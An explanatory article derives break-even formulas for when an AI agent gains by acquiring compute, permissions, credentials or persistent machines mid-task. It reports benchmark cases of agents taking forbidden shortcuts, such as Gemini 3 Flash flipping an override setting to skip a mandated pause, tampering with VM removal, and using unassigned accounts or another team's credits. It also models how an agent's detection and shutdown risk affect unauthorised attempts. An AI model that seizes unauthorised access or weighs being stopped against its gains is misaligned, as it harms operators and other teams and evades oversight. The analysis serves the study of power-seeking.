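# Break-even horizons for AI agents that acquire access, compute or credentials during a task

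## What an agent can acquire during a task, and what the break-even question asks

An AI agent is an AI model that pursues a task by taking many actions with tools, such as running code, editing files or browsing the web. Partway through, it may pause the task to obtain something that would speed up the rest, such as a login, a permission, more processors or a machine that stays switched on. Trying to obtain it takes time, may fail, and sometimes leads the operator to shut the agent down. The break-even horizon is the amount of remaining work above which the time saved by such a step outweighs the time it takes and the risks.

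Suppose an agent is cleaning and merging several years of sales records for a company, and six hours of processing remain on its current machine. It could spend an hour getting a machine twice as fast, including filing the request, waiting for the machine to start, copying the data and checking that the scripts still run. The remaining processing would then take three hours, so the job would finish in four hours instead of six. If only ninety minutes of processing remained, switching would lose time, because an hour of preparation and forty-five minutes of processing add up to an hour and three quarters. The break-even horizon is two hours of remaining work, when switching and staying take equally long. If the new machine were only a tenth faster, the agent would need eleven hours of remaining work to make up the hour spent getting it.

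A run is the agent's whole attempt at the task, from the first instruction to the end. An acquisition is a step the agent takes to obtain access, compute (processing power), credentials or lasting infrastructure to help with the task. The remaining work is the time the agent would still need without the acquisition, measured in the agent's running time, which includes time spent waiting for a program to finish.

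Spending six hours on the old machine is the fallback, the way to finish the task without the acquisition. A break-even horizon compares an acquisition with a fallback, so it makes sense only where a fallback exists. If the old machine had too little memory to merge the records, the agent could only attempt the acquisition or leave the job undone. The example also assumes that the request succeeds, but a fuller calculation has to include the chance that it fails and the chance that the attempt ends the run.

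### Four kinds of acquisition

Concrete cases are easiest to find in *Instrumental Choices* (Wiedermann-Möller, Dung and Andriushchenko, 2026), which introduces a benchmark, or standard set of test tasks, for agents that work through a computer's command line. Each of its seven tasks puts the agent in a small simulated workplace with policies, logs and tools. The agent can reach the goal through an official procedure or through a shortcut that the rules forbid in most versions of the task. In several tasks, the agent takes the shortcut by acquiring something.

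A permission widens what the agent may do under the identity it already has. An acquisition is authorised if the user or the rules of the task allow it, and unauthorised otherwise. For example, an agent that asks its user for the right to write to a folder, and receives it, has acquired an authorised permission. In one of the benchmark's tasks, the agent releases new software in stages and runs into a maintenance period, during which the policy requires it to acknowledge the maintenance and pause. The agent can edit a file containing a setting that overrides the pause. In some runs, Google's Gemini 3 Flash in effect granted itself a permission by switching the override on, then completed the last two stages and switched it off again.

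Credentials are passwords, keys, tokens, accounts and anything else that lets an agent act under an identity that a system recognises. An agent acquires one legitimately when, for example, a database administrator issues it a key on request. In the benchmark's version, the agent must submit a job to a cluster of GPUs, the chips used to train AI models, before a deadline. It has an account for this purpose and can ask for a larger quota or a higher priority. It can also reach a more privileged account that nobody assigned to it, but submitting the job under that account is unauthorised.

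An agent can acquire compute as processors or as the money to pay for them. In another task, a team's cloud credits are about to run out, and its customers will then get slower service. The agent is allowed to scale the team's services and request a budget extension. The workspace also has a tool that can transfer credits from a different team, but the policy forbids this without the finance department's approval.

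Lasting infrastructure is anything that keeps running or stays in storage after the step that created it. The usual example is a virtual machine, a simulated computer that runs on someone else's hardware. Wiedermann-Möller and colleagues give the agent a set of analyses to submit from a virtual machine that is due for removal. The agent can ask for an extension or tamper with the removal controls. In another task, the agent answers support tickets and may leave information for the next day's shift in an approved queue. The unauthorised alternative is to hide notes on the machine for future sessions. The hidden notes don't help with the current day's tickets. Any benefit comes in later runs, so a calculation that stops at the end of the present run gives them no value.

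These kinds overlap. The privileged account on the GPU cluster, for example, is a credential that gives the agent compute. An agent may also need a permission to get a credential, the credential to start a machine, and the machine to finish the work. The break-even calculation then has to include the effort of acquiring all three, because the agent saves nothing until the machine is running.

### The same arithmetic, with different risks

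An hour spent on an acquisition is an hour of lost work, and a machine twice as fast halves the remaining processing time, whether or not anyone approved the acquisition. This is clear in the benchmark, where the rules about each shortcut change but the shortcut itself stays the same. Of the eight versions of every task, five forbid the shortcut, one leaves the policy vague and two permit it. In one of the two that permit it, the shortcut is useless for the task. Transferring credits between teams, for example, takes the same few commands under all of these rules.

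Authorised requests and unauthorised attempts can fail in different ways. A manager may refuse an authorised request or leave it unanswered for half a day, and the agent then returns to its fallback having lost some hours. An unauthorised attempt can also waste time, but it may set off an alarm or break something, which ends the run and leaves the agent unable to return to its fallback. This risk raises the break-even horizon because the agent needs a larger saving to justify it. Unauthorised acquisition can also be faster, which lowers the horizon. For example, taking a key from an open folder may take a minute when requesting one would take a day. Which effect is larger depends on the case.

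A break-even horizon measures only the time saved on one task, so it leaves out some harms. The team that loses its credits, for example, is harmed even though the agent's run takes no longer. An unauthorised acquisition can therefore save time overall and still do more harm than the whole task was worth.

One of the eight versions also blocks the official route to completion. The agent can still use the official tools but can't finish the task with them, so it has no permitted way to succeed. This version tests what agents do without a fallback, and its results provide little evidence about how they weigh time spent against time saved.

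### Useful means and worthwhile means

The general reason to expect AI agents to acquire things is the instrumental convergence thesis, the claim that the same means are useful for many different goals. A faster computer, for example, would help both an agent that merges sales records and one that proves theorems. Omohundro (2007) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would tend to protect themselves, acquire resources and use them efficiently, unless their designers explicitly counteracted these tendencies. Bostrom (2012) gave the thesis its standard wording in *The Superintelligent Will*, arguing that certain intermediate aims raise the chance of success across a wide range of final goals and situations, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. His examples are self-preservation, keeping one's goals unchanged, better thinking, better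 technology and more resources.

A faster computer would be useful to the agent with ninety minutes of work left, but getting one would make it finish later. Bostrom writes that the benefits of a better technology have to be weighed against what it takes to obtain it, learn to use it and fit it to what is already there. Agents without an easy way to gather resources may find the investment "not cost-effective". Omohundro's list, read as a whole, suggests the same, since a system that uses its resources efficiently would not spend an hour to save forty-five minutes.

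Bostrom's most expansive predictions make assumptions about what an agent gives up to acquire resources, and these do not hold for an ordinary task. He imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips, and which acquires resources forever to keep checking that it has made them. This follows because he supposes that the agent gives up nothing relevant to get the resources and has no better use for its efforts. His case for colonising space involves a more familiar trade-off, in which the agent invests once in a single self-reproducing probe and may gain a large part of the observable universe. The faster machine also requires a fixed investment up front, and its benefit grows with the amount of work left. With six hours of sales records, little work is left, so the investment can easily exceed the gain.

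Carlsmith (2021) notes in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* that it would be senseless for most people to devote themselves to founding a billion-dollar company, because the returns to the effort are too low, but that most would cross the street to pick up a cheque for a billion dollars. The money is equally useful in both cases, and people behave differently because of what it takes to get it. Carlsmith uses the example to defend instrumental convergence against the objection that humans do not seem especially hungry for power, and it does answer that objection. It also shows that predicting whether an agent will pursue a resource requires knowing how much effort the resource takes to get, as well as how useful it is.

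Other writers make the thesis depend on the agent's goals. Ngo, Chan and Mindermann (2022), in *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective*, connect acquiring resources with broad goals, which an agent might learn in training and carry into new situations. Completing a merge this afternoon is a very narrow goal by comparison. *Questioning Instrumental Convergence in RLVR* (2026), which studies models trained by reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers, treats the thesis as conditional and notes that agents with different goals may adopt different intermediate strategies. Gallow, in *Instrumental Convergence?*, uses decision theory, the formal study of choice, to ask whether the thesis is true at all.

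Carlsmith addresses time most directly when he discusses what he calls myopic objectives, which concern only the near future. An agent with such objectives is on a tight schedule, so it has less reason to attempt acquisitions that help only in the long run. He adds in a footnote that myopic agents seem more likely to "give up" a form of power once they are "done with it", whereas agents with long-term aims would want to keep it. In the example, an agent that cares only about the merge has no use for the fast machine afterward. An agent whose aims outlast the task can also count later uses, so it needs less remaining work in the current run to justify the same hour of preparation.

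This conjecture is plausible, though Carlsmith cites no experiment for it and does not rely on it heavily. A very capable agent can do a lot of harm in a short time, and the length of time that counts as safe changes as agents become able to do more within it. He also expects demand for agents that pursue long-term objectives, since people and institutions have such objectives. He thinks training on tasks with many steps is likely to produce agents that look further ahead by default.

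### Hours of running time and hours of human work

Whether a break-even horizon of two hours or of eleven matters in practice depends on how much work agents usually have ahead of them. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced the best-known measure of task length, the 50% time horizon. This is how long a skilled human needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models, maintains the current estimates. According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, its staff first estimate how long human experts need for each of more than a hundred software tasks, mostly by paying experts to attempt them. For each agent, they then fit a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time, and find the human time at which that chance is one half.

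The horizon measures task difficulty in human time, not the agent's running time. METR (2026) describes it as the amount of serial human labour a model can replace with a 50% success rate. Agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete, so eight hours of work for an expert might be an hour or two of remaining work for an agent.

METR does not publish the agents' exact times, which vary greatly with the company serving the model and the set-up around it. Anyone who converts a time horizon into remaining work therefore has to assume a ratio of agent time to human time. The conversion can fail for bulk work. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour mathematics problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times, because many people could share them out. A merge of sales records may be easy by this standard and still occupy a machine all day. Extra processors speed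 up work most when it splits into independent pieces, so some of the strongest cases for acquiring compute may be tasks whose time horizon looks short.

No published study appears to have measured a break-even horizon for AI agents directly. Such a study would keep the acquisition the same, gradually increase the remaining work, and record when the acquisition begins to save time and when agents begin to attempt it. These points may differ, since an agent may skip an acquisition that would save time or attempt one that would not. *Instrumental Choices* uses a similar method, but its eight versions vary factors such as monitoring, stakes and permission, not the amount of work. Each run also had a working limit of 1,800 seconds (30 minutes), which is too short for an acquisition that takes an hour, like the one in the example.

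Existing evidence addresses parts of the question. Formal models of planning can show how the value of an early investment changes with the time left to use it. Measurements of waiting times, machine speeds and run lengths help show how much time an acquisition takes and how much it saves. Controlled experiments, mostly on short tasks, record when agents take a shortcut to a resource, and developers' accounts of training, internal use and testing add unplanned cases. Investigations of real incidents can follow an agent over days, but they lack a comparison run in which the agent had less work to do.

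## The arithmetic of break-even

The two-hour horizon for merging sales records comes from comparing two finishing times. Call the remaining work R and the up-front cost of the attempt c, both in hours of running time. Call the speed-up s, so that s = 2 stands for a machine twice as fast. If the agent stays on its current machine, it finishes in R hours. If it acquires the faster one, it finishes in c + R/s hours. The acquisition saves time when R is greater than c + R/s, and rearranging gives the break-even condition:

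R > c·s/(s − 1)

When c is one hour, the formula gives horizons of 2 and 11 hours, as in the earlier example, and 1.1 hours for a machine ten times as fast. Each hour of remaining work saves 1 − 1/s hours, which is about five and a half minutes on a machine 10% faster and fifty-four minutes on one ten times as fast. The agent breaks even when these savings add up to the hour it spent. Even a machine that finished the job instantly would save only R hours, so the horizon never falls below c.

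Halving c halves the horizon at any speed-up. Using a machine ten times as fast as the current one, instead of twice as fast, shortens the horizon by less than an hour. The faster machine still matters on long jobs. With a hundred hours of processing left, the agent would finish in 11 hours on the faster machine and 51 on the slower one. But a job that long is far past break-even on either machine, so which one to choose is separate from whether to switch at all.

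If an acquisition took no time or resources and carried no risk, any speed-up would be worthwhile, however little work remained. In *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?*, Sienicki and Sienicki (2026) give the more general result that adding options cannot lower the best value an agent can attain, provided the old options keep their value and stay available without extra time or resources. They add that real acquisitions take time and may provoke responses that reduce the value of what was acquired.

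Some acquisitions also need upkeep, and some keep saving time in later tasks. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) gives a condition of the same form for an agent that can produce resources for a series of tasks. A new plan takes less total effort than the old one once its accumulated savings exceed the effort of setting it up, switching to it and maintaining it for every task. Suppose a shared database takes an hour to set up, saves fifteen minutes per task and needs five minutes of maintenance each time. The net saving is ten minutes per task, so the database breaks even after six tasks. If maintenance also took fifteen minutes, the database would never break even.

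### Attempts that may fail

An attempt can take its full hour and yield nothing, perhaps because a manager refuses or the scripts won't run on the new machine. Let p be the chance that it succeeds. The agent spends c in either case and saves R(1 − 1/s) hours with probability p, so on average the attempt pays when

R > c/(p(1 − 1/s))

For a machine twice as fast, the break-even horizon is 2 hours if success is certain, 4 hours if the chance of success is one in two, and 20 hours if it is one in ten.

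This assumes that a failure takes as long as a success, which is often too pessimistic. If asking takes ten minutes and the other fifty minutes of preparation follow only after a yes, an agent with an even chance of a yes spends 35 minutes on average. Doing the uncertain part first therefore cuts the horizon from 4 hours to 2 hours and 20 minutes.

After a failed attempt, the hour spent is lost either way and R has not changed. If p has not changed either, a second attempt is worthwhile whenever the first was. But a refusal usually lowers p, because it is evidence that the next request will be refused too. If six hours of processing remain and the new machine would be twice as fast, another one-hour attempt is worthwhile only if its chance of success is above one in three. The agent should try again if it estimates the chance at one in two, and give up if the refusal has lowered its estimate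 to one in four.

*TomasuLLM* (Yu, Huang and colleagues, 2026) measured similar thresholds for software that guesses which commands a coding agent will issue next and runs them early in isolated copies of the workspace. A usable guess saves waiting time, and a wrong one wastes the preparation. For a guess to break even, the command had to take at least roughly one to twelve seconds, depending on how the system had to copy the workspace. The time saved also rose linearly with the share of guesses that the system could use, and extrapolating put break-even near a share of 20%. Because the software around the agent does the preparation here, the 20% does not estimate p for an agent acquiring a login or a machine. But the results do show that both quantities in the formula, the work at stake and the chance of success, can have measurable thresholds.

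### Attempts that may end the run

Any attempt, authorised or not, carries some chance q of ending the run. Let L be the loss if it does, meaning the net value of finishing by the fallback, in hours of running time. If the finished merge is worth 26 hours of running time to the company and six hours of processing remain, L is 20 hours. The agent gets the speed-up only if the run survives and the attempt succeeds, and it loses L with probability q. The attempt therefore pays when

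(1 − q)·p·(1 − 1/s)·R > c + q·L

Take the machine twice as fast, an even chance of success and a stopping risk of 5%, and hold L at 20 hours. The expected loss from being stopped is then one hour, as much as the attempt itself takes, and the horizon rises from 4 hours to about 8.4. Other values give very different results:

| Stopping risk (q) | Horizon if L = 0 | Horizon if L = 20 hours | Horizon if L = 100 hours |
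|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4.0 hours | 4.8 hours | 8.1 hours |
| 5% | 4.2 hours | 8.4 hours | 25.3 hours |
| 20% | 5.0 hours | 25 hours | 105 hours |

Holding L fixed while R grows assumes that longer tasks are worth more. If the merge is worth 26 hours however long it takes, each extra hour of processing reduces L by an hour. The horizon at a 5% stopping risk is then 8 hours instead of 8.4.

The L = 0 column shows that an agent with little left to lose has a low break-even horizon. If it is stopped, it loses only the time spent on the attempt and the chance of a speed-up, so even a 20% risk of being stopped adds just an hour to that horizon. The same inequality gives the largest risk at which an attempt is still worthwhile. With six hours left, that limit is about 2.3% for an agent with 20 hours to lose and about 33% for one with nothing to lose. L can be low because the result is hardly worth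 the remaining hours, because the fallback will probably fail, or because the operator is about to end the run.

Jarne Ornia, Bishop and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Risk Awareness in Rational Agents under Resource Constraints*, prove a related result for an agent whose budget rises and falls with its rewards and which must stop when the budget reaches zero. Losses beyond that point don't affect the agent, a condition they call limited liability. In their example, an assistant has built up 10 points of a user's goodwill and has one answer left to give. A moderate answer has a 90% chance of earning 10 points and a 10% chance of losing 20. An extreme answer has a 95% chance of earning 10 and a 5% chance of losing 100. The moderate answer is better on average, at 7 points against 4.5. But the assistant can lose only the 10 points it has, so for the assistant the extreme answer is worth 9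 points and the moderate one 8.

They find that a small budget and a short horizon favour risky actions. A small budget with a long horizon favours caution, because the agent would forfeit many future rewards if it were stopped. More remaining work can therefore favour an acquisition, because a faster machine would save more time, but it can also count against one, because a more valuable result may be at stake. Their proofs assume a perfectly rational agent that knows all the probabilities, so they describe incentives and don't predict what any existing model will do.

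The operator may lose far more than the agent when an attempt goes wrong. In the same example, the user bears the full consequences of a very bad answer after the conversation has ended. Jarne Ornia and colleagues point out that a heavier penalty for that answer would change nothing, since the agent's loss is already capped at its budget. Rewarding a safe alternative can work. In the break-even formula, an operator can likewise raise the horizon by making the fallback more valuable (increasing L) or detection more likely (increasing q). If L is close to zero, better detection alone does little until q becomes large.

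### When only part of the work gets faster

The speed-up s applies to all the remaining work, but a new resource usually accelerates only some of it. A faster processor, for example, does nothing for the time the agent spends waiting for its own model to produce the next command. Amdahl's law gives the overall speed-up in such cases. If a fraction f of the work goes k times faster and the rest stays the same, then

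s = 1/((1 − f) + f/k)

Amdahl (1967), in *Validity of the single processor approach to achieving large scale computing capabilities*, made the argument in words, against relying on many processors working in parallel. About 40% of the instructions that computers executed in production were data housekeeping, which had to run in sequence. He thought a special-purpose system might halve that share but was unlikely to cut it to a third. The whole job could therefore run at most about five to seven times faster, however many processors shared the rest.

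If 30% of an agent's remaining work goes ten times faster, the remaining work as a whole takes 73% as long, a speed-up of 1.37, and the horizon is about 3.7c. Substituting Amdahl's law into the first formula shortens the expression for the horizon to c/(f(1 − 1/k)). Even with infinitely fast processors, the horizon would be c/f, or 3.3c here. An agent deciding whether a machine is worth getting should therefore first find out how much of its time goes on work the machine would do.

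That share varies widely. Yu and colleagues apply the same ceiling to coding agents, whose time divides between the model and its tools, such as compilers and tests. Tools took 3.6% of the run in one long programming task and 74% in another, so eliminating tool time would speed up the first by a factor of 1.04 and the second by 3.84. To break even, getting a faster machine for the tools would need at least 28c of remaining work in the first task and about 1.4c in the second. Other measurements differ on what is typical. *Agentic AI Workload Characteristics* (2026) attributes 71–98% of run time to the model, while *From LLM Inference to Agentic Workloads* (2026) finds that other components dominate in half of ten applications. In *AgentCgroup* (2026), tools take between 0% and 86% of active time, depending on the task.

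### Waiting for an answer

Many authorised acquisitions involve little work and a long wait. Suppose the request and the setup take the agent c hours of its own effort, and the approval takes a further w hours to arrive. If the agent sits idle until then, the whole delay counts as up-front cost, and the horizon is (c + w)·s/(s − 1). If it carries on with the fallback in the meantime, the horizon is

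w + c·s/(s − 1)

Suppose getting a machine twice as fast takes an hour of effort and a four-hour wait. An agent that sits idle during the wait needs more than 10 hours of remaining work to save time, while one that keeps working needs more than 6. If the machine is only a tenth faster, they need more than 55 and 15 hours. The busy agent wastes none of the four hours, but the wait still reduces its gain because less work is left for the faster machine. If the approval comes too late to be useful, the busy agent has lost only the minutes it took to ask.

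Engineers who run large computing jobs make the same distinction when they save checkpoints, which are copies of a job's state from which it can restart. The job may stop while the copy is written, or it may continue. *Optimal Checkpointing Period* (2013) describes the range between these cases with a number from 0 to 1, and counts only the part of the saving time that delays the computation. Saxena, Hukerikar and colleagues also count only the delay in *Optimal Checkpoint Interval with Availability as an Objective Function* (2024). They note that saving the full state of a large system takes several minutes in the background but typically delays the job by only seconds.

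An agent can only work during a wait if its software allows this and some of the task doesn't depend on the answer. According to Yu and colleagues, current set-ups wait for one batch of commands to return results before the model issues the next. In 212 published runs on long coding tasks, the average run spent 9,315 seconds inside tools and saved only 54 seconds by running commands at the same time. A request to a person is easier to leave open than a command, since the agent can file it and return to it later. But if the set-up treats the request as another command, the agent will do nothing until someone replies.

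### Making a task possible

All of these horizons assume a fallback. If the merge does not fit into the old machine's memory, a larger machine provides feasibility instead of speed, and the acquisition has no minimum amount of remaining work. Let V be the value of the finished task in hours of running time, and T the time the agent would need once it had the new machine. The attempt is worthwhile when

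(1 − q)·p·(V − T) > c

Suppose the agent can do the merge only on a machine with more memory, where it would take half an hour and be worth three hours. Getting the machine takes an hour and succeeds half the time. After subtracting processing time, the expected return is an hour and a quarter, so the attempt is worthwhile even though only half an hour of processing would follow it. If the machine only sped up a half-hour job, it could never save the hour spent getting it. The agent can also accept a risk of up to 20% of being stopped, since it would lose only a result it had no other way to get.

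*Scores Are Not Decisions* (2026) sets up a similar payoff for agents that choose which tools to acquire before they start on a request. It subtracts the cost of the tools from the value of the task, using a conversion rate to put both in the same units. A set that lacks a necessary tool is insufficient, and each unnecessary tool lowers the payoff. The agent doesn't know in advance which tools are necessary, so it must use estimates to decide when to stop acquiring them. The same uncertainty affects permissions and credentials. An agent may believe that it needs a login to finish when a slower route exists, in which case it should have compared the finishing times with and without the login.

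Confusing the two cases can cause large errors in either direction. An observer who sees an agent spend an hour getting access for ten minutes of work may conclude that it overvalues access, even if getting it was the only way to finish. An agent that assumes it can't work around any obstacle will spend hours acquiring access when the fallback would have taken minutes.

### Protection against interruption

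A machine that stays switched on may be no faster than the old one and still save time, because the agent is less likely to lose its work. Let λ be the chance per hour that an interruption wipes out everything done since the acquisition decision, and suppose that this chance is small. Over R hours, the chance of an interruption is about λR. When one occurs, it destroys on average half of the R hours, so the expected loss is about λR²/2. Protection that costs c hours and removes the danger therefore pays when

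R > √(2c/λ)

With c at one hour and an hourly risk of 2%, the horizon is 10 hours. An exact calculation, which allows for several interruptions in the same run, gives 9.7. The expected loss grows with the square of R because a longer run is more likely to be interrupted and likely to lose more when it is. A protection that takes four times as long to set up therefore needs only twice as much remaining work to break even.

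Work that the agent has already done may be at risk too. If five hours of finished processing would also be lost, the horizon drops from 10 hours to 6.2. A single backup halfway through protects the agent only partly, because the agent can still lose the work from either half. The backup halves the expected saving and raises the horizon to about 14 hours.

The formula has the same form as a rule for saving checkpoints. In *A First Order Approximation to the Optimum Checkpoint Interval*, Young (1974) proposed that a computer running a job that might fail at random should save it at intervals of √(2·Ts·Tf), where Ts is the time needed to save and Tf is the average time between failures. Since Tf is 1/λ, this is the same expression with Ts in place of c. In his example, a save took 15 seconds and failures came about every 14.7 hours, which gave an interval of 21 minutes.

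Saxena and colleagues' short derivation of Young's result also shows why the two expressions match. If Tf is the mean time between failures, Tc the interval between saves and Ts the time for one save, then saving takes (Tf/Tc)·Ts between one failure and the next, and the failure loses half an interval of work on average. The total is smallest when these two losses are equal. The time for one save then equals the expected loss of work over one interval, which is the break-even condition for a single protective step. But Young's rule is for choosing how often to save, while the horizon here is for deciding whether to make a single lasting acquisition.

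The limits of the checkpoint rule also apply here. *Checkpointing algorithms and fault prediction* (2013) traces the approximation to the assumption that failures waste only a small share of the run. *A Scalable and Extensible Checkpointing Scheme for Massively Parallel Simulations* (2017) cautions that the rule gives a rough estimate, because it assumes a constant failure rate and saving time, and the failure rate may be hard to estimate. Young notes that failures tend to cluster in practice because people wrongly think they have fixed the cause. An agent whose session has just crashed might reasonably use a λ above its long-run average for the next few hours.

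An acquisition may offer both speed and protection. Suppose an hour's work gets the agent a machine that is 10% faster and also removes a 2% hourly risk of losing everything. The speed-up alone would break even with 11 hours of work remaining, and the protection alone with 10. Together they break even at about 6.4 hours. Counting only the speed-up therefore makes some persistent machines look much less worthwhile than they are.

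### Working to a fixed budget

Operators often limit how long a run may last. Call the limit B, and suppose that the task has 12 hours of work left, that B is 8 hours and that an unfinished task is worth nothing. The agent cannot finish by carrying on. With a machine twice as fast, it can finish if

c + R/s ≤ B

If getting the machine takes one hour, the agent finishes in 7 hours and meets the 8-hour limit. If it takes three hours, the agent needs 9 hours and misses the limit. By the first formula, both acquisitions save time, since the horizons are 2 and 6 hours and 12 hours of work remain, but the three-hour acquisition doesn't save enough to meet the limit. A one-hour acquisition makes it possible to finish tasks that would take between 8 and 14 hours without the machine. Shorter tasks fit within the limit anyway, and longer ones exceed it even with the machine.

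The agent also has to switch early enough. Every hour on the old machine uses an hour of the budget but saves only half an hour of work on the new one. In the one-hour case, the agent can spend up to two hours on the old machine before switching. It then has 6 hours of budget left and 10 hours of work at the old machine's speed, which is just enough time for an hour of preparation and five hours of processing on the new machine.

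A budget can change how much risk an agent should accept. An agent that would miss its deadline using the fallback has an L of zero, so it loses little by accepting a low chance of success or a high stopping risk. An agent with a little time to spare can lose a task it would otherwise have finished. If it has 7 hours of work, an 8-hour limit and an acquisition that takes an hour and a half, a failed attempt leaves it half an hour short. The formula for attempts that may fail misses this loss because it counts only the hour and a half spent on the attempt, not the failure to finish the task.

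Some tasks have no fixed size, and the agent does as much as it can in the time available. It might check more of the merged records or test more versions of a program. Gustafson (1988) argued in *Reevaluating Amdahl's Law* that most users of parallel computers work this way, enlarging the problem when they get a more powerful machine and keeping the run time about the same. On problems enlarged this way, his group at Sandia National Laboratories achieved speed-ups of more than 1,000 with 1,024 processors. Between 0.4% and 0.8% of the work was sequential, which would have limited the speed-up to roughly 110 to 200 on a problem of fixed size.

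An agent that fills its budget gains from the acquisition when the faster machine does more in the remaining B − c hours than the old one would do in B. This is true when B exceeds c·s/(s − 1), which is the first break-even condition with the budget in place of the remaining work. In an 8-hour run, an agent that spends an hour acquiring a machine twice as fast gets through 14 hours' worth of checking instead of 8. This condition does not depend on the size of the original task, so such an agent may have good reason to acquire compute even when very little of its assigned task remains.

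### What the formulas assume

Amdahl's law and Young's rule are established results. The break-even conditions for an agent's acquisitions are an original derivation from expected times.

Break-even formulas count every hour as equally valuable. But if a company needs a merge on Monday, any effort an agent spends to finish it on Saturday afternoon instead of Saturday evening is wasted. The formulas also average over outcomes, so a small chance of losing a hundred hours counts the same as a certain loss of a few. An operator who cannot tolerate the large loss should require a longer horizon than the formulas give.

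The break-even calculation treats its inputs as constant throughout the run and independent of one another, but in practice they often affect one another. An agent may lower c by taking a key it has found instead of requesting one, which raises q, or it may write a careful request that takes longer but is more likely to succeed. The remaining work, R, also has to be known, although for speed gains an average estimate is enough because the saving is proportional to R.

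Errors in the speed-up matter most when it is small. If the agent expects a machine to be 20% faster and gets 10%, the horizon is 11 hours instead of 6. If it expects a machine eleven times as fast and gets one ten times as fast, the horizon grows by less than a minute. With a modest speed-up, it may be worth timing a small sample of the work on the new machine before moving the rest, provided the agent adds the test time to c.

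## What formal models say about time and investment

An agent can compare the remaining work with a break-even horizon only if it has some idea of how much work remains, and it often has none. For example, a program may fail in a new way each time the agent repairs it. Computer scientists study this situation as the ski-rental problem. A skier can rent skis at a fixed price per day or buy a pair for the price of many days' rent, and doesn't know how long the season will last.

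A skier who buys skis on the first day wastes money if the snow melts on the second, but renting through a long season can cost many times the purchase price. The standard rule is to rent until the total rent equals the purchase price, and then buy. If the season ends before that, renting was the cheapest choice. If it continues, the skier pays the price once in rent and again to buy the skis, so the total is never more than twice what buying at the start would have cost. No rule that fixes the day of purchase in advance guarantees a noticeably better ratio for every season.

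For an agent, staying on the old machine is like renting, where the rent is the extra time the work takes. Suppose getting a machine twice as fast takes an hour (c = 1, s = 2). The new machine would do each hour of the old one's work in half an hour, so each hour on the old machine wastes half an hour. After two hours, the wasted time equals the hour needed to switch, so the agent should switch then. In general, it should switch after c·s/(s − 1) hours, which is the break-even horizon. In effect, the agent uses the time it has already worked as its estimate of the work to come.

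If the task turns out to need 12 hours on the old machine, this agent works for two hours, spends one hour switching and finishes in five more. The total is eight hours, compared with seven if it had switched at the start. The agent never finishes more than an hour later than the best possible time. The worst case is a task that ends just after the switch, which takes three hours instead of two, so the finishing time in this example is at most one and a half times the best. The factor of two applies to the extra time.

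An agent can improve the guarantee by switching at a random moment within the two hours, with later moments more likely. Its average extra time is then at most e/(e − 1), or about 1.58, times the best possible. The fixed rule does badly on tasks that last slightly more than two hours. A random moment avoids this because no task length is the worst for every possible switching moment.

These guarantees are for an agent that knows nothing about the length of its task. Suppose instead that it knows from past jobs that three in four take one hour and the rest take thirteen. The average job takes four hours, which is above the two-hour horizon, so switching at the start reduces the average time from four hours to three. But an agent that works for an hour first, and switches only if the job is still running, finishes in 2 hours and 45 minutes on average. An estimate of the average R is enough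 to choose between acquiring now and never acquiring, but an agent that can wait and learn also needs to consider the spread of possible lengths.

### Investments that build on each other

One acquisition can make the next easier to get. *Cookie Clicker* (Demaine et al., 2018) analyses this kind of growth in the computer game of the same name, in which the player produces cookies and can spend them on items that raise the rate of production. The fastest way to reach a target number of cookies is to buy items at first, then stop buying and wait.

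A player makes one cookie an hour and can buy an item that costs 10 cookies and adds one cookie an hour. Saving for the item takes 10 hours, and production then doubles. Reaching M cookies takes M hours without the item and 10 + M/2 hours with it, so buying the item saves time only if M exceeds 20. The break-even formula gives the same answer with c = 10 and s = 2.

A second item at the same price takes five hours to save for, but it raises production by half instead of doubling it. Buying it shortens the total time if the target exceeds 30 cookies. A third item does so above 40, and each further item needs a target 10 cookies higher. With a target of 45, the player finishes fastest by buying three items, which takes 29.6 hours instead of the 45 needed without any. A fourth item would delay the finish by about 15 minutes.

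The player should buy first because an item costs the same at any time and produces for longer if bought early. An agent that risks being stopped has another reason to acquire things early. If a finished merge is worth 26 hours of running time, being stopped with six hours of work left would lose the agent 20 hours of net value, and being stopped with one hour left would lose it 25. An agent that knows its task is long should therefore acquire what it needs near the start, while one that doesn't know should wait, as in the ski-rental problem. An agent that acquires something several hours into a run may be doing so only because it has discovered how long the job is.

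A small item can also be worth buying as a step towards a large one. Suppose the game also offers an item that costs 100 cookies and adds 100 an hour. Saving for it directly takes 100 hours, but a player who buys the 10-cookie item first can afford it after 60. Similarly, an agent might spend an hour getting a credential that has no direct use in the task but shortens the wait for a machine by three hours.

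### How much to invest

The game fixes the price of each item, but an agent can often choose how much effort to put into an acquisition. Hunter-gatherers have the same choice when they make tools, and *When is technology worth the trouble?* (Ugan, Bright and Rogers, 2003) models it. Making or improving a tool takes time away from getting food, and it is worth spending more time on a tool that its owner will use more.

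Suppose an agent can spend a quarter of an hour tuning its current machine to run one and a half times as fast, an hour getting a machine twice as fast, or four hours setting up one three times as fast. The best choice depends on how much work remains:

| Remaining work | Best choice | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|
| Under 45 minutes | No investment | 1 |
| 45 minutes to 4.5 hours | A quarter of an hour | 1.5 |
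| 4.5 to 18 hours | One hour | 2 |
| Over 18 hours | Four hours | 3 |

Compared with doing nothing, the four-hour option breaks even when 6 hours of work remain. With 10 hours left, it would save time, but the one-hour option would save more. An acquisition can therefore more than break even and still be the wrong choice. A fishing net lasts for many trips, so its maker can recover the effort over months, whereas an agent whose machine disappears at the end of the run has to recover all of its effort within one task.

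### Time in the theory of power-seeking

Several researchers have tried to prove versions of the instrumental convergence thesis, and their models treat time very differently. Benson-Tilsen and Soares (2016), in *Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals*, describe a universe divided into separate regions. At each step the agent chooses an action in every region, and its resources determine which actions are available. They call an investment a "cheap lunch" if it returns all the resources it uses and yields something new. Their example is solar panels, which eventually return the energy used to build them.

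"Formalizing Convergent Instrumental Goals" proves that an agent will take resources from a region it doesn't care about if a "cheap lunch" there lets it reach a better outcome. If the agent does care about the region, the improvement has to exceed the most it could lose there. The model counts the resources that an investment ties up, but the agent values only the final state of the universe, not how soon it is reached, so a ten-hour delay makes no difference to it.

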